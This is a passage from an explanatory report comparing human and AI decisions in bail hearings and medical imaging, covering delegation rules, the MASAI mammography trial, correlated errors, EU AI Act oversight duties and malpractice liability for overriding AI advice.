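The table, from an earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), shows how often the judge and the algorithm agreed.

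| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the algorithm | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the algorithm | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The judge's overall error rate was unchanged.

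The algorithm alone did worse than the judge, whether or not the judge saw its recommendation. It would have demanded cash bail in about 36% of cases, against the judge's 25%, and significantly more of its demands were needless. It did not clearly make up for this by catching more people who would go on to be arrested. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested, the data favour the judge. Below that ratio, the data do not settle which did better. The data did not favour the algorithm at any ratio the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

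The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide the cases from the same facts that the PSA uses. It too was harsher than the judge and called for more unnecessary cash bail. This result comes from one prompt to an old model, so it is weak evidence of how current models would decide.

These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method.

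### Why the two studies disagree

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| Main outcome | Missed court date or new arrest | New arrest |
| Algorithm's cut-off | Adjusted to match each judge's release rate | The one the county used |
| Judge without the algorithm | Not observed | Observed |
| Algorithm alone compared with judges | Better than about 90% of them | Worse |

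The cut-off may matter most. An algorithm can rank people by risk better than a judge and still make more mistakes if its designers set the cut-off too strictly. For example, a hypothetical court might have 1,000 defendants, 250 of whom would be arrested again if released on a signature bond.

| Who decides | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released, then arrested | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
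| Judge | 250 | 170 | 170 | 340 |
| Algorithm, strict cut-off | 360 | 235 | 125 | 360 |
| Algorithm, judge's rate of cash bail | 250 | 155 | 155 | 310 |

The algorithm makes more errors than the judge when it uses its strict cut-off, as in Dane County, but fewer when it imposes cash bail at the same rate as the judge, as in the mid-Atlantic city. The result also depends on how bad each error is. If needless cash bail were only half as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested, even the strict algorithm would do better than the judge.

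The Dane County trial compares the judge with the algorithm at the algorithm's own cut-off, so it shows that the county should not hand its decisions to the current algorithm, but not whether the judge is better at identifying risky defendants. This distinction matters less in the mid-Atlantic city, because the algorithm recommended release for about 84% of defendants and the judges released 83%.

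The studies also define detention differently. A defendant who pays bail and leaves counts as released in the mid-Atlantic study, but as having received cash bail in the Dane County study. The Dane County measure also treats cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested after release on a signature bond, even if they would have paid bail and been arrested anyway.

The algorithms also differ. The mid-Atlantic city developed its own and updated it several times using data on local defendants, which may well make it harder for judges to beat. Ben-Michael and colleagues also report one result for the whole county, while the mid-Atlantic judges varied widely. If Dane County's judges resembled the best tenth of those judges, the two findings would not conflict.

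### When an override adds information

Judges have room to improve on pretrial risk tools. In a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, these tools had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, well below the 0.85 of the AI that the radiologists used. The scores leave out much of what determines whether someone misses court. Some of that may be impossible for anyone to predict, though, in which case a judge who tries will only add noise.

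The rule for updating odds that applied to the radiologists also determines how strong a fact must be to justify an override. In Dane County about 25% of defendants were arrested again, which is odds of 1 to 3. A judge who considers both errors equally bad should demand cash bail only when the risk is above 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. For an average defendant, the judge needs a fact that is at least three times as common among people who go on to be arrested as among those who don't. A credible threat against a witness might qualify. If a missing telephone number is 1.2 times as common, it raises the risk from 25% to about 29% and should not change the decision. A broken leg justifies an override because it is very strong evidence that the formula doesn't already include, and few facts in a bail report meet both conditions.

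Judges are especially at risk of double counting facts that the formula already includes. The mid-Atlantic algorithm gave points for being on probation or parole, but among defendants with the same score, both groups of judges were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole. This resembles the radiologists' double counting of a shadow that the AI's assessment already included. The judges' adjustment could be sensible if the algorithm gave parole too little weight, but misconduct was slightly higher under a model that imitated their use of such facts than under the algorithm.

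Judges have little chance to learn which of their overrides are mistakes. If they release someone against the algorithm's advice and the person is arrested, they may hear about it. If they needlessly detain someone, neither they nor researchers can observe how the person would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who went on to misbehave, but this would help only with mistaken releases.

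Making judges follow the algorithm more often does not reliably improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova and colleagues found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct changed little. Letting only the best judges overrule the algorithm would also be hard, because even with 37,855 cases, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best ones.

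## Assigning each case to the person or the AI

Identifying which judges should be allowed to overrule an algorithm takes more cases than most courts have. An organisation can instead use *delegation*, a rule that sends each case to the person, the AI or both. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing the work was associated with larger gains, but that finding comes from comparing different experiments. The chest X-ray experiment allows a more direct estimate because the same radiologists worked with and without the AI.

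### Weighing errors against time

Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best delegation rule for their X-rays. The AI's probability for a finding costs almost nothing to produce, so the rule uses it to sort the cases. At each level of that probability, there are three options. The AI can decide alone, a radiologist can decide without seeing the AI's probability, or a radiologist can decide after seeing it. The rule chooses the option with the lowest value of

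*m* × expected decision loss + cost of the person's time.

The decision loss is measured in missed findings, and *m* is the dollar cost of one missed finding. A false alarm counts as half a missed finding, which is how the typical radiologist in the experiment weighed the two. A radiologist's time costs $10 per case, about what the researchers paid. The cost is the same with the AI because the AI did not make radiologists faster.

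Suppose that, on 100 X-rays to which the AI assigns the same probability, the AI alone would make errors equivalent to 12 missed findings and a radiologist would make errors equivalent to 10. Paying the radiologist $1,000 to read them would prevent the equivalent of two missed findings, which is worthwhile only if preventing each one is worth more than $500. Nobody knows the true value, so the researchers calculated the best way to assign cases for a wide range of values.

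### Who should read which X-ray

When the AI put the probability of a finding below 20%, radiologists gave better answers if they saw that probability, but the AI alone did better still, so involving a radiologist added cost and error. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better than the AI, and often did best without seeing its probability. A radiologist working with the AI was therefore the best choice in few cases.

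The main results are for airspace opacity, a white patch on the lung. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As the cost rises, radiologists take on up to 51% of cases, most of them without the AI. The AI decides the other 49% however costly a miss is, because it makes the fewest errors on them. This rule reduces errors and saves $4.90 per case compared with having a radiologist read everything.

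The rule would be very different for a radiologist who updated correctly, without underweighting the AI or double counting shared evidence. On average, this radiologist would do at least as well with the AI's probability as without it, so there would be no reason to hide it. If a missed finding cost $10,000, the rule would still leave 21% of cases to the AI, because the radiologist would make the same decision. The radiologist would handle the rest with the AI's help. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that training radiologists to use the AI could be valuable.

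Their rule considers one finding at a time. If the AI rules out airspace opacity with high confidence but its prediction about the heart is uncertain, a radiologist still has to open the X-ray, which removes much of the time saving. Too few patients had an AI probability above 80% to show who does best on those cases. The rule also treats the specialist panel's answers as correct. When the researchers measured the AI against the participants' pooled opinion instead, it was only about average, so by that standard the rule would probably assign it fewer cases.

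### Learning when to defer

To build a delegation rule, developers need past cases with the AI's output, people's answers and the correct answer. The simplest rule sets cut-offs on the AI's confidence. A more complex method, called *learning to defer*, trains the AI and the rule together. Training penalises the system for the AI's errors on the cases it keeps and for the person's errors on the cases it passes on. The AI can then specialise in cases that people find hard, so it may score worse alone but contribute more to the team. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* cites work by De Toni and colleagues showing that finding the best such rule is computationally infeasible in general, so developers have to use approximations.

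One weakness is that the past cases show how people behaved before the rule existed. A radiologist who knows that the AI keeps the clear cases will expect every X-ray that arrives to be difficult. Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may change their expectations in this way (citing Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) or respond strategically, but their calculation assumes that neither happens. Knowing that the AI was unsure is also a kind of AI advice, so a radiologist who learns why a case arrived could again double count the evidence, the mistake that hiding the AI's probability was meant to prevent.

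A second weakness is that a rule based on the AI's confidence sends nobody to check the cases where it is confident and wrong. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* illustrates this with an AI that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1 to 10. The newest version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 44.5% of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Many interval cancers are not visible at screening, so not all of the lower scores were mistakes. But a rule that reserved human attention for the top score would have given more than half of the interval cancers less scrutiny.

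A rule can also work differently after the software changes. The older version of the same AI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, so the same cut-off would have selected different women.

### AI-sorted breast screening in Sweden

The largest randomised test of a delegation rule is the Swedish MASAI trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, and the analysis excluded 19 of them.

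In standard European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, the AI first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial therefore compared one or two radiologists with AI against two without it, and the AI never decided alone.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
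|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main question was whether the AI-supported method would miss more cancers that surfaced later, known as interval cancers. Their rate was 0.88 times that of the standard method, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, and the method passed because the whole interval was below that limit. The Lancet's press release, carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), describes a 12% reduction, but the interval also includes no reduction and a modest increase.

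The larger share of cancers found at screening is statistically significant, but the extra detections may not all have helped patients. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers would have fallen by about as many. Some may have been slow-growing cancers that would have surfaced later, and finding those early could help. Others may never have caused harm, and finding those (overdiagnosis) exposes women to unnecessary treatment. Chance may also have put more cancers in the AI group. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

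The saving in labour is clearer. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, the trial sent about 90% of mammograms to one radiologist each. That works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer, close to the measured reduction of 44%.

The trial cannot show whether the extra detection came from sending the riskiest cases to two readers or from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both. It also cannot show synergy, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone or one radiologist worked without AI. It does show that a hospital system can sharply reduce human readings without an evident loss of safety.

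Other studies have tested the AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial that compared several ways of reading the same women's mammograms. The AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (0.93 to 1.04), and the AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many (1.00 to 1.09). Both met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists. Sánchez cites a trial in which an AI checked 900 people with diabetes for eye damage without a specialist reviewing its answers. It detected 87.2% of those with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, meeting targets set in advance with the US regulator.

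England is now starting a larger trial. The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that researchers will assess mammograms at 30 sites.

### When both make the same mistakes

Delegation and joint decisions both depend on the person and the AI making different mistakes. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* classifies each case by whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. If the team always keeps an answer that the two agree on, any case that both get wrong stays wrong, so the team's accuracy cannot exceed 100% minus the share of those cases.

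Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 2% of cases, so a team that sided with the right party in every disagreement would be right 98% of the time. If the person instead misses eight of every ten cases that the AI gets wrong, both are wrong in 8% of cases, and the team's maximum accuracy falls to 92%.

A fixed rule for settling disagreements rarely makes a team more accurate than both the person and the AI. A team that always sides with the AI, for example, gives the same answers as the AI. The paper cites a theorem by Peng and colleagues showing that rules based only on the two parties' overall accuracy generally cannot produce this synergy. A team needs some sign of whether the person or the AI is right in each case.

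A rule that treats "yes" and "no" answers differently trades one kind of error for another. For example, 100 of 10,000 women might have cancer, and a radiologist and an AI might each detect 80% of cancers and correctly clear 95% of healthy women. If their errors are unrelated, the results are as follows.

| Rule for calling a woman back | Cancers missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
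| One reader flags her, working alone | 20 | 495 | 515 |
| Both readers must flag her | 36 | 25 | 61 |
| Either reader may flag her | 4 | 965 | 969 |

Calling a woman back only when both readers recommend it gives by far the highest accuracy, but misses nine times as many cancers as calling her back when either one does.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, make a stronger claim about overlapping errors. In their model, the person and the AI each receive a noisy signal about the right answer, then report an answer and a confidence level. The paper claims that once the correlation between the person's and the AI's errors passes a threshold, no rule using these reports can beat the better of the two. It gives the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time, and says they probably cannot improve by combining their answers if the correlation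 between their errors is 0.8.

The claim is false in their own model. If two parties are equally good, the best rule is to follow whoever is more confident. Let *d* measure how well each party's signal separates the two possible answers, and let *r* be the correlation between the noise in their signals. The combined signal then has a strength of

*d* × √(2/(1 + *r*)),

which is greater than *d* whenever *r* is below 1. The table applies this to two parties who are each right 75% of the time.

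| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the best combination | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.0% | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 77.3% | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 75.2% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 75.0% | 0 |

There is no threshold at which gains become impossible, but they become very small well before the errors coincide completely. The paper's practical warning therefore still holds, even though its theorem does not. A gain of 0.2 points would rarely justify a second reader's time, and real people report their confidence less reliably than the model assumes. The radiologists and their AI read the same X-ray, which may be why even the ideal combination of the two ranked patients only slightly better than the AI alone.

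### The duty to oversee under EU law

Many laws and regulators call for a person to oversee the AI, regardless of what a delegation rule would recommend. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's high-risk category includes many medical devices and many systems used in hiring, credit and policing. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

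The article also says that overseers should remain aware of automation bias, or relying too much on the system's output. It does not mention the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output, or require anyone to count how often this happens. Another article requires providers to state how accurate the system is, but that describes the AI alone. A hospital could therefore give its overseers every power on the list and never learn whether they made decisions better or worse.

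Measuring this would require recording the AI's output, the person's decision and, eventually, the correct answer. Hospitals could do that for conditions with a reliable later test, but courts mostly could not because of the selective labels problem.

The Act's rules were originally to apply from August 2, 2026 for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and from August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest. Whether Article 14 already binds a provider depends on the kind of system and the outcome of that proposal.

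### Blame for rejecting the AI's advice

Liability may influence doctors more directly than a duty to oversee does. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports on experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people each judged cases in which a radiologist missed an abnormality and the patient was harmed.

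In one case, the radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. The share of jurors who sided with the patient depended on what the AI had done.

| What jurors learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 73% |

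In the second case, a missed lung cancer, 79% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Jurors who knew the AI's error rate were also less likely to blame a radiologist who had contradicted it.

The headline about doctors who "disagree with AI" is broader than the evidence. The study found that jurors punish a wrongful override more than a missed error. Because the radiologist was wrong in every version, it did not test whether jurors punish a doctor for correctly rejecting a false alarm, which would rarely lead to this kind of lawsuit.

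That asymmetry still matters for how doctors use AI. A radiologist risks much more blame by rejecting a flag that turns out to be correct than by accepting a false alarm, which usually leads only to another scan. Radiologists who try to avoid blame will wrongly reject fewer flags, but they will also correct fewer of the AI's false alarms. Bernstein warns that they may order unnecessary follow-up tests to protect themselves. In screening, where few people have the disease, most flags can be false alarms, so there could be many of these tests.

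The researchers later tested whether reviewing a scan twice could protect radiologists from blame. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who reviewed a scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and still missed the bleed, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. Reading everything twice would use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save.

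*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) is about treatment rather than detection. In the study, 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice to give either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

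The study concludes that people judge a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, but about equally for accepting or rejecting nonstandard advice. Grouping the US results by the dose the patient received shows why.

| Dose the doctor gave | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

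Giving the dose the AI recommended raised the rating by 0.42 points, whichever dose it was. Giving the standard dose raised it by 0.29 points, whatever the AI recommended. When the AI recommends the nonstandard dose, the doctor can get only one of these increases, so the two doses get similar ratings. When the AI recommends the standard dose, a doctor who rejects the advice gets neither increase.

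German doctors also rated rejection of standard advice as less reasonable than acceptance (5.31 against 6.03). This matters because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, while US courts rely on juries. The participants answered in 2023 and 2024, and attitudes to AI may have changed since.

Invented cases may not predict real verdicts, since participants read a short summary and heard no opposing lawyers. Real lawsuits involving AI are still scarce. Richard Anderson, who runs the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, has seen almost none, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association nonetheless called in November 2026 for laws shielding clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

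### Keeping a person in charge at some cost in accuracy

An organisation might reasonably let a person overrule an AI even if this lowers average accuracy. One reason is that the person may prevent rare disasters, as a referee argued in objecting to the 2024 meta-analysis. But rare errors are hard to measure. Even with more than 100,000 women, the MASAI trial could not establish whether AI-supported reading reduced interval cancers. Planting serious errors in the work that reviewers check would be a quicker test, although reviewers who know about it may be more alert than usual.

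Another argument is that an AI's accuracy can drop when its patients, equipment or surroundings change. Sánchez cites a model that hospitals were already using to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUC was only 0.63 in an independent test.

A reviewer can limit the damage from such a drop. In the earlier example of an AI that was right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overrode 5% of its correct answers and corrected 30% of its errors lowered the team's accuracy by 1.5 points. If the AI's accuracy falls to 70%, the same reviewer raises the team's accuracy by 5.5 points, to 75.5%. The reviewer improves average accuracy if the AI spends more than about a fifth of the time at the lower level.

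This assumes that the reviewer stays equally alert. The reviewer may not, given the proposed "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less often. Regularly testing the AI on recent cases with known answers might detect a drop in its accuracy sooner, and with less work, than having a person check every answer.

Accountability is a third consideration. A patient or defendant can demand reasons from a named doctor or judge, who can lose a licence or be reversed on appeal. Responsibility for an AI's decision may be spread among its developer, the hospital that bought it and the people who use it. In August 2026, the American Medical Association published a framework insisting that doctors remain central to care, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). But holding someone accountable is fair only if they have real control. Bettelheim quotes researchers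 at Johns Hopkins University who argue that responsibility shifts unduly to clinicians because they seem to control the technology. A doctor who has seconds to check each answer may be blamed for an error they could not have prevented.

Finally, the correct decision can depend on values that people dispute. The X-ray rule is based on the typical radiologist's view of how bad a false alarm is, but a patient who dreads unnecessary surgery might disagree. In Dane County, the judge's advantage over the algorithm depended on how needless cash bail was weighed against a new arrest. Accuracy data cannot determine how much weight each harm should get.

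This is a strong argument for letting people set the cut-offs, but a weaker one for letting each reviewer override individual cases. Reviewers who each apply their own values would treat similar patients or defendants differently. A hospital or court could set the ratio publicly, let the AI apply it, and allow exceptions when a patient's wishes or the facts of a case call for them.
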